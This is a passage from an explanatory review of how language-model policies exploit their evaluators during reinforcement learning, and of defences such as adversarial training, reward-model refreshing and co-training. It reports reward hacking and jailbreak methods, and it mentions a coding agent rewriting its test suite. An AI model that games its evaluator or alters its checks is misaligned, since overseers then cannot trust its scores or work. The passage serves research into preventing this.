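The Go programs differ from language models in training and purpose, but researchers have also measured how a language model's resistance to attack changes with its size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters as classifiers, mostly to choose between two labels. Two of their tasks used human preference comparisons of the kind used to train reward models. For each input that a classifier labeled correctly, the main attack used the model's gradients to search for a short string that would flip the label when added to the end of the input.

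Larger evaluators were not reliably harder to exploit. When models from the open Pythia family judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among the newer Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed somewhat harder to exploit when judging harmlessness, but not clearly so when judging helpfulness.

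Training on successful attacks, known as *adversarial training*, improved robustness much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the string slightly forward in the input, although no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

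Howe and colleagues then compared the compute that each side needs. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep its success rate at 2%. For example, if the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, the attacker would need only 10 times as much compute to counter 100 times as much adversarial training. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This trend is the study's best evidence that scale could solve the problem, but that conclusion relies on extrapolating beyond the sizes tested.

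Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute needed to *jailbreak* chat models, meaning to make them answer harmful requests. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The figures below are the average compute, in trillions of arithmetic operations, at which an attack reached a 50% success rate.

| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten attempts, smallest model | Success within ten attempts, largest model |
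|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Attacker model that rewrites the request | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The gradient search took 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but that model has 14 times as many parameters, and each step of the search runs it more than 100 times. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model. The extra compute may deter an outsider, but it does not protect an evaluator used in training, because the developer supplies the compute for every score. Protection there depends on how many attempts it takes to find an exploit, and the two simpler attacks still nearly always succeeded within ten.

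These results show only how models respond to hostile inputs in general, because a jailbreak makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, not overrate bad work. Direct measurements on large evaluators are consistent with them, however. The 35-billion-parameter judge that Lyu and colleagues tested still had a serious blind spot.

### When the policy improves too

A more capable evaluator usually comes with a more capable policy, since developers build both from their newest models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings, and scored capability on a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. Success depended mostly on the capability gap between attacker and target. Attackers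 stayed effective when they were at least as capable as the target, but success fell quickly once the target was more capable.

If the same holds for evaluators, upgrading the evaluator makes it harder for an unchanged policy to exploit, but upgrading both leaves it about as exploitable as before. Developers would then benefit from using an evaluator more capable than the policy, because the evaluator's advantage begins to grow quickly just past equal capability. They can do this for every policy except the strongest, for which no stronger evaluator exists.

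Capability did not fully explain resistance to attacks, since four early Llama models resisted them much better than their benchmark scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that specific choices in the models' safety training were responsible. As with the classifiers, training against attacks could protect a model more than general skill does.

The evaluator can also fall behind in particular skills. Suppose it judges plans well only when their consequences appear within a day, and the policy learns to plan a year ahead. The policy could then propose a plan that looks good for the first day and goes badly later. The process that taught the policy to plan further ahead, perhaps practicing longer tasks or chaining short predictions together, could also teach the evaluator, but only if the evaluator goes through it too. A reward model that finished training before the policy learned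 this skill does not benefit.

### One network for both roles

One way to keep the policy and evaluator equally capable is to make them parts of the same network. Each gets its own output layer, or *head*, on top of shared internal layers.

1. The policy head proposes an action.
2. A person asks the evaluator head what the action would do. If the action is to turn on a machine, the person might ask how the temperature in the room will change, and the head might answer that there is a 30% chance it will fall.
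3. The person uses the answers to score the action, and the score trains the policy head.
4. The person also questions the evaluator head about its answers, compares them with alternatives and grades them. The grades train the evaluator head.
5. Both kinds of training update the shared layers, and both heads see the same data, including the output of any tool the policy uses.

The evaluator only has to predict consequences as well as the policy does. Whatever the policy has learned about the consequences of its plan is in the shared layers, and gradient descent can train the evaluator head to output it. This extends Leike's argument about a copy that has the information needed to locate the trojan. Here the evaluator also keeps up with the policy during training, whereas a frozen copy contains only what the policy had learned when the developer made the copy.

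The grade in step 4 is the weak point, because training will favor something other than the policy's beliefs whenever that earns a better grade, and a person may grade a plausible falsehood above a surprising truth. The policy may also rely on a fact that the evaluator head never learns to state. Some of what guides the policy's behavior may also lie outside the network, for example in notes it has written or in another model it has delegated work to. The evaluator then has the same knowledge only if it can read and understand those as well.

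### Shared errors

An evaluator that shares a network with the policy can use what the policy has learned, but sharing doesn't help with what neither has learned. KataGo's network has one head that proposes moves and another that predicts the winner, and both learn from the same games, which KataGo plays against itself. Every game ends with a winner, so the evaluator head's labels were perfectly reliable, but both heads still mishandled the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discouraged KataGo from exploring such positions.

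The shared ignorance may also have protected KataGo during its own training, because it rarely encountered the ring flaw. For a language model, this protection lasts only until sampling or gradual drift produces an output in the shared blind spot.

Networks with different weights, and even different architectures, can also share errors when their training methods are similar. The original ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet without further training it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It also won 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 visits. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would be expected to win no games against these opponents. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked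 KataGo bot.

Shared errors matter more than accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. A policy answers math problems, and an evaluator solves each problem itself and accepts the policy's answer if the two match. Both solve 80% of problems. Suppose first that the evaluator is a separate model whose errors are unrelated to the policy's, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. The evaluator then accepts a wrong answer on 0.4% of problems. Now suppose the evaluator is a copy of the policy that fails on 80% of the problems the policy fails on, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases. It accepts a wrong answer on 8% of problems.

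| | Separate evaluator | Copy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it solves | 80% | 80% |
| Correct answers it accepts | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 2% | 40% |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 88% |

The copy gives the right verdict more often, so it would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test, but it accepts wrong answers 20 times as often. On problems where it shares the policy's misconception, it also rejects the correct answer if the policy produces it, so training reinforces the misconception.

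Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models from a single pretraining run, and those models had a milder version of this problem. A developer with trusted labels to identify the policy's wrong answers can measure the problem directly by comparing acceptance rates on those answers.

A model that grades its own revisions has the same problem, even without training. If it rewrites an essay ten times and keeps each change that raises the grade, the grade can rise while the essay gets no better. A grader from a different pretraining run would catch some of these changes, for the same reason that adding one strengthens an ensemble.

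### Finding one flaw

The optimist can answer that the evaluator has the easier task, because it needs to find only one serious flaw to reject an output, while a policy that hides bad work must hide them all. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each. The reviewer will notice at least one 97% of the time, so the policy would not benefit from submitting bad work even to a mediocre reviewer.

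The calculation assumes that the reviewer's misses are random. If the reviewer instead always notices three of the ten kinds of flaw and never notices the other seven, it still notices 30% of flaws, and at first it rejects every program that has all ten. But once the policy learns to avoid those three kinds, its programs pass every time with the other seven flaws in them. The policy needs to find only one kind of bad output that the evaluator accepts, and can then keep producing it.

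A better evaluator still helps if it notices more kinds of flaw, because bad work then has fewer ways to pass. In Gao and colleagues' tests, larger reward models withstood more optimization before quality fell. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also acknowledges that current systems may be exploitable mainly because they are less competent than they seem, and that the problem could fade as they improve. KataGo, for instance, struggles with positions that require careful counting. In 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward and a 35% chance that they never would. Its definition of "solved" allowed some successful attacks, as long as nobody could practically use them to cause a catastrophe.

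Making an evaluator more robust may also reduce its accuracy. In 2022, the image classifier with the strongest proven resistance to small input changes correctly classified about 84% of ordinary images, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Howe and colleagues, however, found that their classifiers usually did as well or better on ordinary inputs after adversarial training. A developer who hardens an evaluator should therefore repeat the capability test, because the evaluator may no longer match the policy.

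## Refreshing the evaluator during training

A policy gains from a blind spot only while the evaluator keeps accepting the flawed outputs. Most of the experiments so far used a *frozen* evaluator, which the developer trained once and left unchanged while the policy trained against it. An *online* evaluator keeps learning during the run. When the policy drifts into a blind spot, some of its flawed outputs turn up among the samples the developer labels, and the next version of the evaluator scores them lower. The argument for online evaluators is that the policy's advantage exists only because the evaluator doesn't change, and that the evaluator has to be right only about the outputs the policy currently writes.

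In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained Atari agents on a frozen reward model, and in some games the agents raised the learned reward without playing well. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a language-model assistant with regularly renewed human feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the method to that work and say it was meant to make reward models more reliable on high-scoring outputs, where they had little training data.

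### The loop

A *refresh* retrains the evaluator on newly labeled outputs of the current policy.

1. Train the policy against the current evaluator for a set number of steps.
2. Sample outputs from the policy as it now stands.
3. Collect trusted labels for those outputs.
4. Retrain the evaluator on the new labels, with or without the old ones.
5. Resume training against the new evaluator, from the current policy or an earlier version of it.

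A developer could label every output and do without a learned evaluator. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* points out that InstructGPT's 300,000 training episodes were few enough for people to label by hand. This is less realistic when outputs take a long time to judge. Each run in the exposure study by Lyu and colleagues generated 76,800 outputs, and if each took an hour to check, checking one run would take about 38 years of full-time work. Developers therefore label a fraction of the outputs and rely on the evaluator to generalize to the rest. They have to choose how often to refresh the evaluator, which outputs to label, whether to keep old labels, and whether to restart the evaluator and the policy from earlier versions.

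### The estimated gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what refreshing is worth. With one frozen reward model, the gold reward is d(a − b·ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Now suppose that the developer uses k reward models in turn, each for a distance of d/k. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the k rounds together add up to

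d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Refreshing therefore raises the gold reward by b·d·ln k. This happens because the curve is steepest at the start of a round, and each new reward model puts the policy back there.

With the earlier illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the policy reaches a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.72 with a single reward model. With four reward models (the original and three refreshes), it reaches 3.24 at the same distance.

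| Reward models used (k) | Distance covered with each | Gold reward at d = 2.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 4.19 |

The estimate assumes that distances add up, so that four moves of 0.68 take the policy 2.72 from its starting point. This has some support, because in the unpenalized runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It would fail if the policy partly undid in one round what it had learned in the previous one. The estimate also assumes that a and b are the same in every round, which is more doubtful. A policy that has already improved has less left to gain, as was true of the larger policy in the 2022 experiment.

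The formula also cannot hold for large k, since it predicts that quality grows without limit as refreshes become more frequent. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance per round, which they did not measure. Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling of √2·d in these units, or 3.84 here, which gives a rough idea of where the formula fails. The table's value for eight reward models is above that ceiling. The value for four, 3.24, is 84% of the ceiling, which would require a very good evaluator, so it is better read as an optimistic estimate.

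Refreshing also does not reduce the part of the error that a captures, such as the effort that selection wastes on random noise, because every new reward model has noise of its own. Nor does it help when the labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from the same people, watching from the same angle, would have rewarded the same trick.

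### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. A new reward model (70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs) learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

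Refreshing the reward model helped considerably. Under the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance for every tested way of combining old and new data. But most settings improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Within each round, the new reward model's scores matched the gold scores well while the policy's outputs still resembled the labeled ones. The scores then diverged again, fastest in the first round.

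The experiment compared three ways of handling old labels. Training on the labels from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The results suggest this was mainly because the full collection was larger, not because old examples kept the evaluator from forgetting old exploits. By the fourth round, it was four times as large as the other two datasets, and more labels delay overoptimization even without refreshing. When the number of labels was equal, training on a sample from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest labels alone.

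In the newest-only setting, the reward model in round four learned from exactly as many labels as the one in round one, yet the round-four policy did not collapse. The improvement must therefore come from which outputs the developer labeled. Keeping the labels from every round is still the sensible default. Over four rounds, this means training reward models on ten rounds' worth of data instead of four, but the extra compute usually costs less than the labels.

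Keeping the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old labels. Averaging the scores of all reward models so far, or averaging their weights, worked no better than using only the newest one. With the larger reward models, however, averaging the scores or using the lowest one worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

The policy's starting point mattered more. In each round, Wolf and colleagues started the policy from its original version, from its version at the end of the previous round, or from a blend of the two. Restarting from the original was the most robust. The policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. After such long training, its outputs varied too little for a better reward model to help much. The policy that started from a blend improved steadily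 on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

This comparison has two limitations. Restarting the policy departs from the formula by Gao and colleagues, in which the policy continues, so the experiment does not test the b·d·ln k estimate. Each round also lasted 6,000 steps, long enough in the early rounds to push the policy past its peak. The failure of the continuing policy is therefore evidence that refreshing the evaluator after quality has fallen is too late, but it is much weaker evidence about refreshing while quality is still rising.

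The experiment doesn't show whether the reward model should restart too, because the reward model always began from the same checkpoint. Continuing to train the old reward model takes less compute, but the model may keep some of its tendencies to overrate. Restarting removes those tendencies along with everything else the model learned, so restarting makes sense only if the developer has kept the old labels.

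### Which outputs to label

Random samples give an unbiased estimate of how good the policy's outputs are, which the developer needs anyway to notice when the gold score starts to fall. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also bases his trust in reward models on random labeling, because a reward model trained on a random subset of tasks only has to generalize to more tasks of the same kind.

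But labeling random samples is an inefficient way to find exploits. Suppose the evaluator in the audit example accepts 20% of all outputs. Outputs that claimed to be correct without showing any work made up 4% of the policy's outputs and passed 60% of the time, so they account for 12% of accepted outputs. Outputs with an opening phrase but no solution made up 0.5% and passed 90% of the time, so they account for 2.25%. Labeling 1,000 random outputs would find about 40 examples of the first pattern and 5 of the second, while labeling 1,000 accepted outputs would find about 120 and 22.

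But a developer who labels only high-scoring outputs misses good work that the evaluator wrongly rejects. This matters on hard tasks, where a few correct answers in an unusual form may be the only legitimate alternative to an exploit. Splitting the labels between random and high-scoring outputs meets both needs, as long as the developer computes the gold score from the random part alone.

### Retraining on known exploits

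A developer who has already identified the policy's exploits might train the evaluator directly on examples of those exploits instead of collecting new labels. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* while studying a method they call Dynalize.

Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the total score during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs and their scores. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to reward, and it may add one written penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every output against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the output's score. A penalty comes off the list when no sampled output triggers it.

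The study trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counseling and short stories, and used outside benchmarks as the gold score. The counseling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training signal | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward model's own score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
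| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The policy that trained on the reward model alone earned the higher reward but did worse on both benchmarks. By the end, about 60% of its counseling replies began with "Okay," and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. The penalties made the decline much smaller but did not eliminate it. The best checkpoint with penalties also beat the best one without them, so stopping the unpenalized run at its peak would not have closed the gap.

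Baldo and colleagues then used the discovered habits to retrain the counseling reward model. They paired replies that triggered at least one penalty with replies to the same prompt that triggered none and that the old reward model had scored in its top quarter. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score rose and then fell as before while the reward kept climbing, but the habits that emerged were mostly different. Adding penalties helped again under the new reward model.

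This is good evidence that correcting a list of known exploits does not make a reward model safe to optimize, but weaker evidence against refreshing in general. The retraining happened once, and the new labels came from the old reward model and the penalty list, not from people. An output with an unlisted fault that scored in the old model's top quarter went into the new data as an example of good work. The penalties, by contrast, could change every five steps, and a different, larger model proposed them. The study does not separate the effect of more frequent updates from the effect of outside judgment.

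The policy kept developing new bad habits despite the penalties. In the counseling run, the first penalty entered the list at step 5 and the twentieth at step 187, near the end of the run. In the story run, a penalty against excessive length returned at step 45 after an earlier one had dropped off the list. Each task also had only one run with penalties and one without. A model identifies the habits to penalize, so a habit that it rates as good writing would never enter the list.

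### Refreshing before an exploit takes hold

The loop works only if the new evaluator arrives before training has made an exploit common. The number of training steps available depends on how fast the policy collects rewards from the exploit.

As a rough guide, the patterns exploited in the runs by Lyu and colleagues had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded outputs before exploitation took hold. The unsupported claim of correctness in the audit example is rewarded 6.1 times per step at the start. If that rate stayed constant, it would reach 234 rewards after about 38 steps and 804 after about 132.

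The rate at which a pattern collects rewards rises during training, because each reward makes the pattern more frequent. In the main runs, the first patterns to take hold collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate on average. Lyu and colleagues fitted the curve ln t = 5.64 − 1.03·ln x, where x is the exposure in rewards per step and t is the step at which exploitation takes hold. For an exposure of 6.1, the curve gives about 44 steps, with 90% of cases between roughly 23 and 82. Exploitation may come even sooner, since in the six runs with only two seeded patterns it took hold at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. For a pattern like the unsupported claim, a developer would be prudent to refresh the evaluator every 15 or 20 steps.

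That interval has to include the time it takes to sample, label and retrain. If training continues while people label, the new evaluator will score a policy that has changed since they judged its outputs. If a lab's runs complete 20 steps an hour and its labelers need two days, the policy will have trained for almost 1,000 more steps by each refresh, several times the length of the exposure runs. The lab could pause training, which leaves hardware idle, or lower the learning rate so that the policy changes less between refreshes.

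Noticing an exploit early also depends partly on luck. In the counseling run with penalties, the proposing model looked for new habits every five steps, but no penalty explicitly covered replies beginning with "Okay" until step 47. Until then, the share of such replies grew just as it did in the run without penalties. After one exploit is fixed, another may soon follow. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues with two seeded patterns where a second one took hold, it did so 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first.

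These reward counts and delays would differ for other policies and tasks, but a developer can measure exposure again after each refresh and adjust the interval. These measurements can also miss a fast change. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* discusses retraining a policy when it meets new situations, and warns that the policy's own behavior may change those situations faster than the developer updates the reward model. For example, a coding agent that learns to rewrite its test suite can make every later task in that code base unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A policy that reasons about its grader could change just as abruptly.

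### Whether refreshing amounts to adversarial training

Safety researchers disagree about how reassuring online feedback should be to developers. Optimists argue that the finished product is the policy, and the reward model is only a tool for training it. A determined attacker may always be able to fool the reward model, but training doesn't involve one. Each batch of labels supports a little more optimization, and the next batch corrects whatever went wrong. On this view, a reward model with many blind spots needs more labels but isn't dangerous. Larger models have tended to learn more from each label, which suggests that the number of labels needed will fall.

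Critics accept the loop but question how much labeling it needs. Refreshing is an informal kind of adversarial training, because it trains the evaluator on outputs that fooled it. Researchers who do adversarial training deliberately, with far more compute aimed at finding attacks, still end up with models that new attacks can fool, so there is little reason to expect the informal version to do better. The number of labels needed may grow modestly with the length of the run if correcting one exploit also teaches the evaluator about similar ones, but it may grow explosively if most exploits need their own examples. The critics also think that experience so far is a poor guide to how much labeling future training will need. RLHF has mostly brought out skills that the model had already learned from human text, which takes few steps. Training a policy to do something better than any person would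 take many more, giving it more chances to find an exploit between refreshes.

The Go results fit both accounts. Alternating training protected KataGo against the adversaries it had practiced against, which is the local robustness that the optimists rely on, but a new adversary still beat it often. A policy in training resembles the old adversaries if it changes slowly and the new one if it changes a lot between refreshes. The disagreement is therefore largely about rates, which a developer can measure on a given run. The optimists are right about that run if each refresh needs fewer labels than the last to restore agreement with the gold score, and the critics are right if the number of labels stays level or grows while new kinds of exploit keep appearing.

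The two sides also disagree about how much harm a late correction does. Optimists think a policy that briefly exploited its evaluator is a somewhat worse product, and that commercial pressure will get it fixed. Critics worry that rewarding bad behavior even briefly may teach the policy something that later training does not remove, and that the policy may respond to the correction by exploiting the evaluator in less noticeable ways. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues support a mild version of this worry because their overoptimized policies recovered poorly, but those policies were far too small to hide anything.

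A developer who shares the worry can use more compute to avoid ever rewarding the exploit in the final policy. The developer trains a trial copy of the policy for one stretch and labels its outputs. If the labels disagree with the evaluator's scores, the developer retrains the evaluator, discards the copy and starts a new one from the same checkpoint. If they agree, the developer keeps the copy and moves on to the next stretch. This applies the restarts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues to short stretches instead of the whole run, so the policy can keep its progress from earlier stretches. The method depends on the quality of the labels, and a labeled sample can miss a rare exploit. If a stretch takes three attempts on average, the run needs about three times as much compute and three times as many labels.

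## Training the evaluator against the policy

Refreshing the evaluator corrects a blind spot only after the policy has found it. *Co-training* updates the evaluator and the policy against each other in the same loop, so the evaluator's training includes a search for its own errors. Co-training is a stronger reply than refreshing to the objection, which treats the evaluator as fixed. Optimization that can find blind spots for the policy to exploit might also help the evaluator correct them.

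The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that a reward function is usually static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. The paper suggested making the reward function an agent that looks for situations where it gives a high reward and a person would give a low one. Bukharin and colleagues note that the paper did not implement this, and that having people find the disagreements would be expensive. The proposal also required the checking agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) did without this requirement, proposing to train copies of one agent against each other.

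### The loop

Let V(x, y) be the evaluator's score for output y on prompt x, and let c(x, y) be the trusted label, 1 for good work and 0 for bad.

1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The policy's update raises the average of V minus β times the KL divergence from its starting point.
3. An attacker searches for outputs with a high V and a c of 0. The attacker can be the policy itself, a copy with other instructions or a separate model.
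4. The evaluator's update reduces the gap between V and c on the outputs from steps 1 and 3, and on stored outputs from earlier rounds.
5. The loop returns to step 1 with both models changed.

The label c in step 4 keeps the evaluator accurate. Without it, an evaluator trained only to give the policy low scores would end up rejecting everything, and one trained only to agree with the policy would end up approving everything. Every working method therefore uses a signal from outside the policy and evaluator, and the methods differ mainly in where that signal comes from.

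### Adding successful attacks to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues' attack on reward models looks for answers that one model scores high and another scores low. They turned it into a training method called Adv-RM. In each round, they train an attacker against the current reward model and keep its successful attacks. They pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the reward model scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, a newly trained attacker of the same kind no longer succeeds.

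No person labels the new pairs. The outside signal is the original preference data plus the assumption that extreme disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer.

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on the new reward models, starting both the policies and the reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter chat model. The policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the best checkpoint was only slightly better than with ordinary RLHF. Adv-RM therefore delays the decline in quality much more than it raises the peak. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits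 to them.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. An LLM judge preferred the answers of policies trained with adversarially trained reward models, and those policies also drifted less from their starting point.

### Updating the evaluator at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every step of policy training, using math problems with known answers. The reward model read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. In the main experiment, the policy and the reward model each had 1.5 billion parameters.

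1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the reward model's scores drive a GRPO update.
2. A rule-based checker picks out an answer whose final result matches the reference. This is the good example.
3. A language model rewrites the good example so that it reaches a wrong result, which the checker confirms. This is the bad example.
4. The reward model's update raises the score of the good example relative to the bad one.

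The labels therefore come from the checker and the reference answers. In a test on 1,098 answers, half of them correct, the checker accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It also rejected 204 correct answers, mostly because it could not read their format. Only its acceptances are reliable, so Cooper takes all its good examples from accepted answers.

With a frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. The accuracy for that run is lower still in the paper's results table, at 29.7%. With Cooper, which updates the reward model during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The updates thus made the reward model much harder to exploit, and its accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 89.7% throughout the run, almost the same as before training.

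However, a policy trained on the checker's verdicts alone reached 57.55% on MATH500, so the learned evaluator added only half a percentage point. Cooper depends on a reliable checker, and a developer who has one has less need for a learned evaluator. Hong and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

A second limitation is that Cooper skips the reward model's update for a question when none of the policy's answers passes the checker, because it then has no good example. This will happen most often on hard questions, which is where Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit their judges. Cooper also makes its bad examples by rewriting correct answers, so the reward model may never train on the exploit that the policy is using.

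### Training the evaluator to give low scores

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, did without new labels. They fine-tuned a reward model to minimize

(average score of the best-of-64 output − average score of a reference policy's output) + β × (prediction error on human comparisons).

Best-of-64 sampling serves as the adversary because it always picks the output that the current reward model scores highest. The first term lowers that score, and the second raises it again if the human comparisons support it. This produces a *pessimistic* reward model, which gives a high score only where the data justify one, whereas an ordinary reward model can give any score to outputs unlike its training data.

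Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter models as both policy and evaluator. They trained the policies with PPO, then used a 32-billion-parameter judge to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty during policy training | KL divergence reached | Summaries preferred to the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
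| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The pessimistic model's result is notable because the best-of-64 opponent stays within about 3.2 nats of the policy it samples from, while the final policy moved 114 nats from the reference policy. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, and a KL penalty takes far less work than adversarial training. The pessimistic reward model had a clearer advantage on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where its policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. This comparison is also more trustworthy because the model that scored the reviews had supplied the training labels, so it was the true reward for the task.

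### Prover-verifier games

In a *prover-verifier game*, the policy plays a helpful role, writing correct solutions that convince the evaluator, and a sneaky role, writing incorrect solutions that also convince it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran the game on grade-school math problems with known answers.

Each round starts by training a new evaluator to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The training data combine solutions from the original policy and from the policies of all earlier rounds, and half of the solutions are correct. The policy then restarts from its original version and trains against this evaluator. A solution that scores below its batch's average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above the average gets a reward equal to its margin over the average, positive if its correctness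 fits the policy's role and negative if not. Both the evaluator's training and the policy's reward therefore depend on the known answers.

Kirchner and colleagues analyze an idealized form of this game in which the policy can be any function from problems to solutions, and the evaluator chooses its strategy first, given that the policy will then respond as well as possible. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the evaluator accepts all the helpful policy's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect solution that any policy could write. Real networks cannot represent every function, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

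In the experiments, the sneaky policy needed more training steps with each round to find convincing wrong solutions. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful policy's work more accurately in later rounds. A policy trained only on correctness solved more problems, but its solutions became so strange that people had trouble checking them. Kirchner and colleagues use the term *legibility tax* for the accuracy that a policy gives up to stay checkable.

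The game worked when the evaluator had between 0.1% and 1.6% of the policy's pretraining compute. When the two were the same size, the evaluator did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky policy can more easily simulate the mistakes of an evaluator similar to itself, although they say badly chosen training settings could be the cause.

They also ran the plain loop, in which the policy has no roles and its only reward is the evaluator's score. They stopped each round once the policy's accuracy had fallen below 20%, then added the policy's correct and incorrect solutions to the evaluator's training data. Overoptimization generally came later with each round for evaluators of every size, including those as large as the policy, but evaluators with 0.3% to 1% of the policy's compute benefited most.

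This is the most direct evidence on co-training an evaluator against an equally capable opponent, and it is unfavorable. Adv-RM, Cooper and the pessimistic reward model gained robustness with evaluators about the same size as the policy, but none faced an opponent trained on ground truth about which of its outputs were wrong. Adv-RM's attacker came closest, using a second reward model in place of ground truth. Whether an equally capable evaluator can withstand its opponent seems to depend on how hard that opponent searches for its mistakes.

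Two later papers address other weaknesses of the game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* argues that Kirchner and colleagues' protocol has important theoretical limitations. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. They train a solver for correctness and freeze it, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution for the evaluator. In its helpful role, the translator is penalized for changing the solver's answer. It kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. The evaluator was again smaller than the policy, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with 7 billion.

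### Cycling and forgetting

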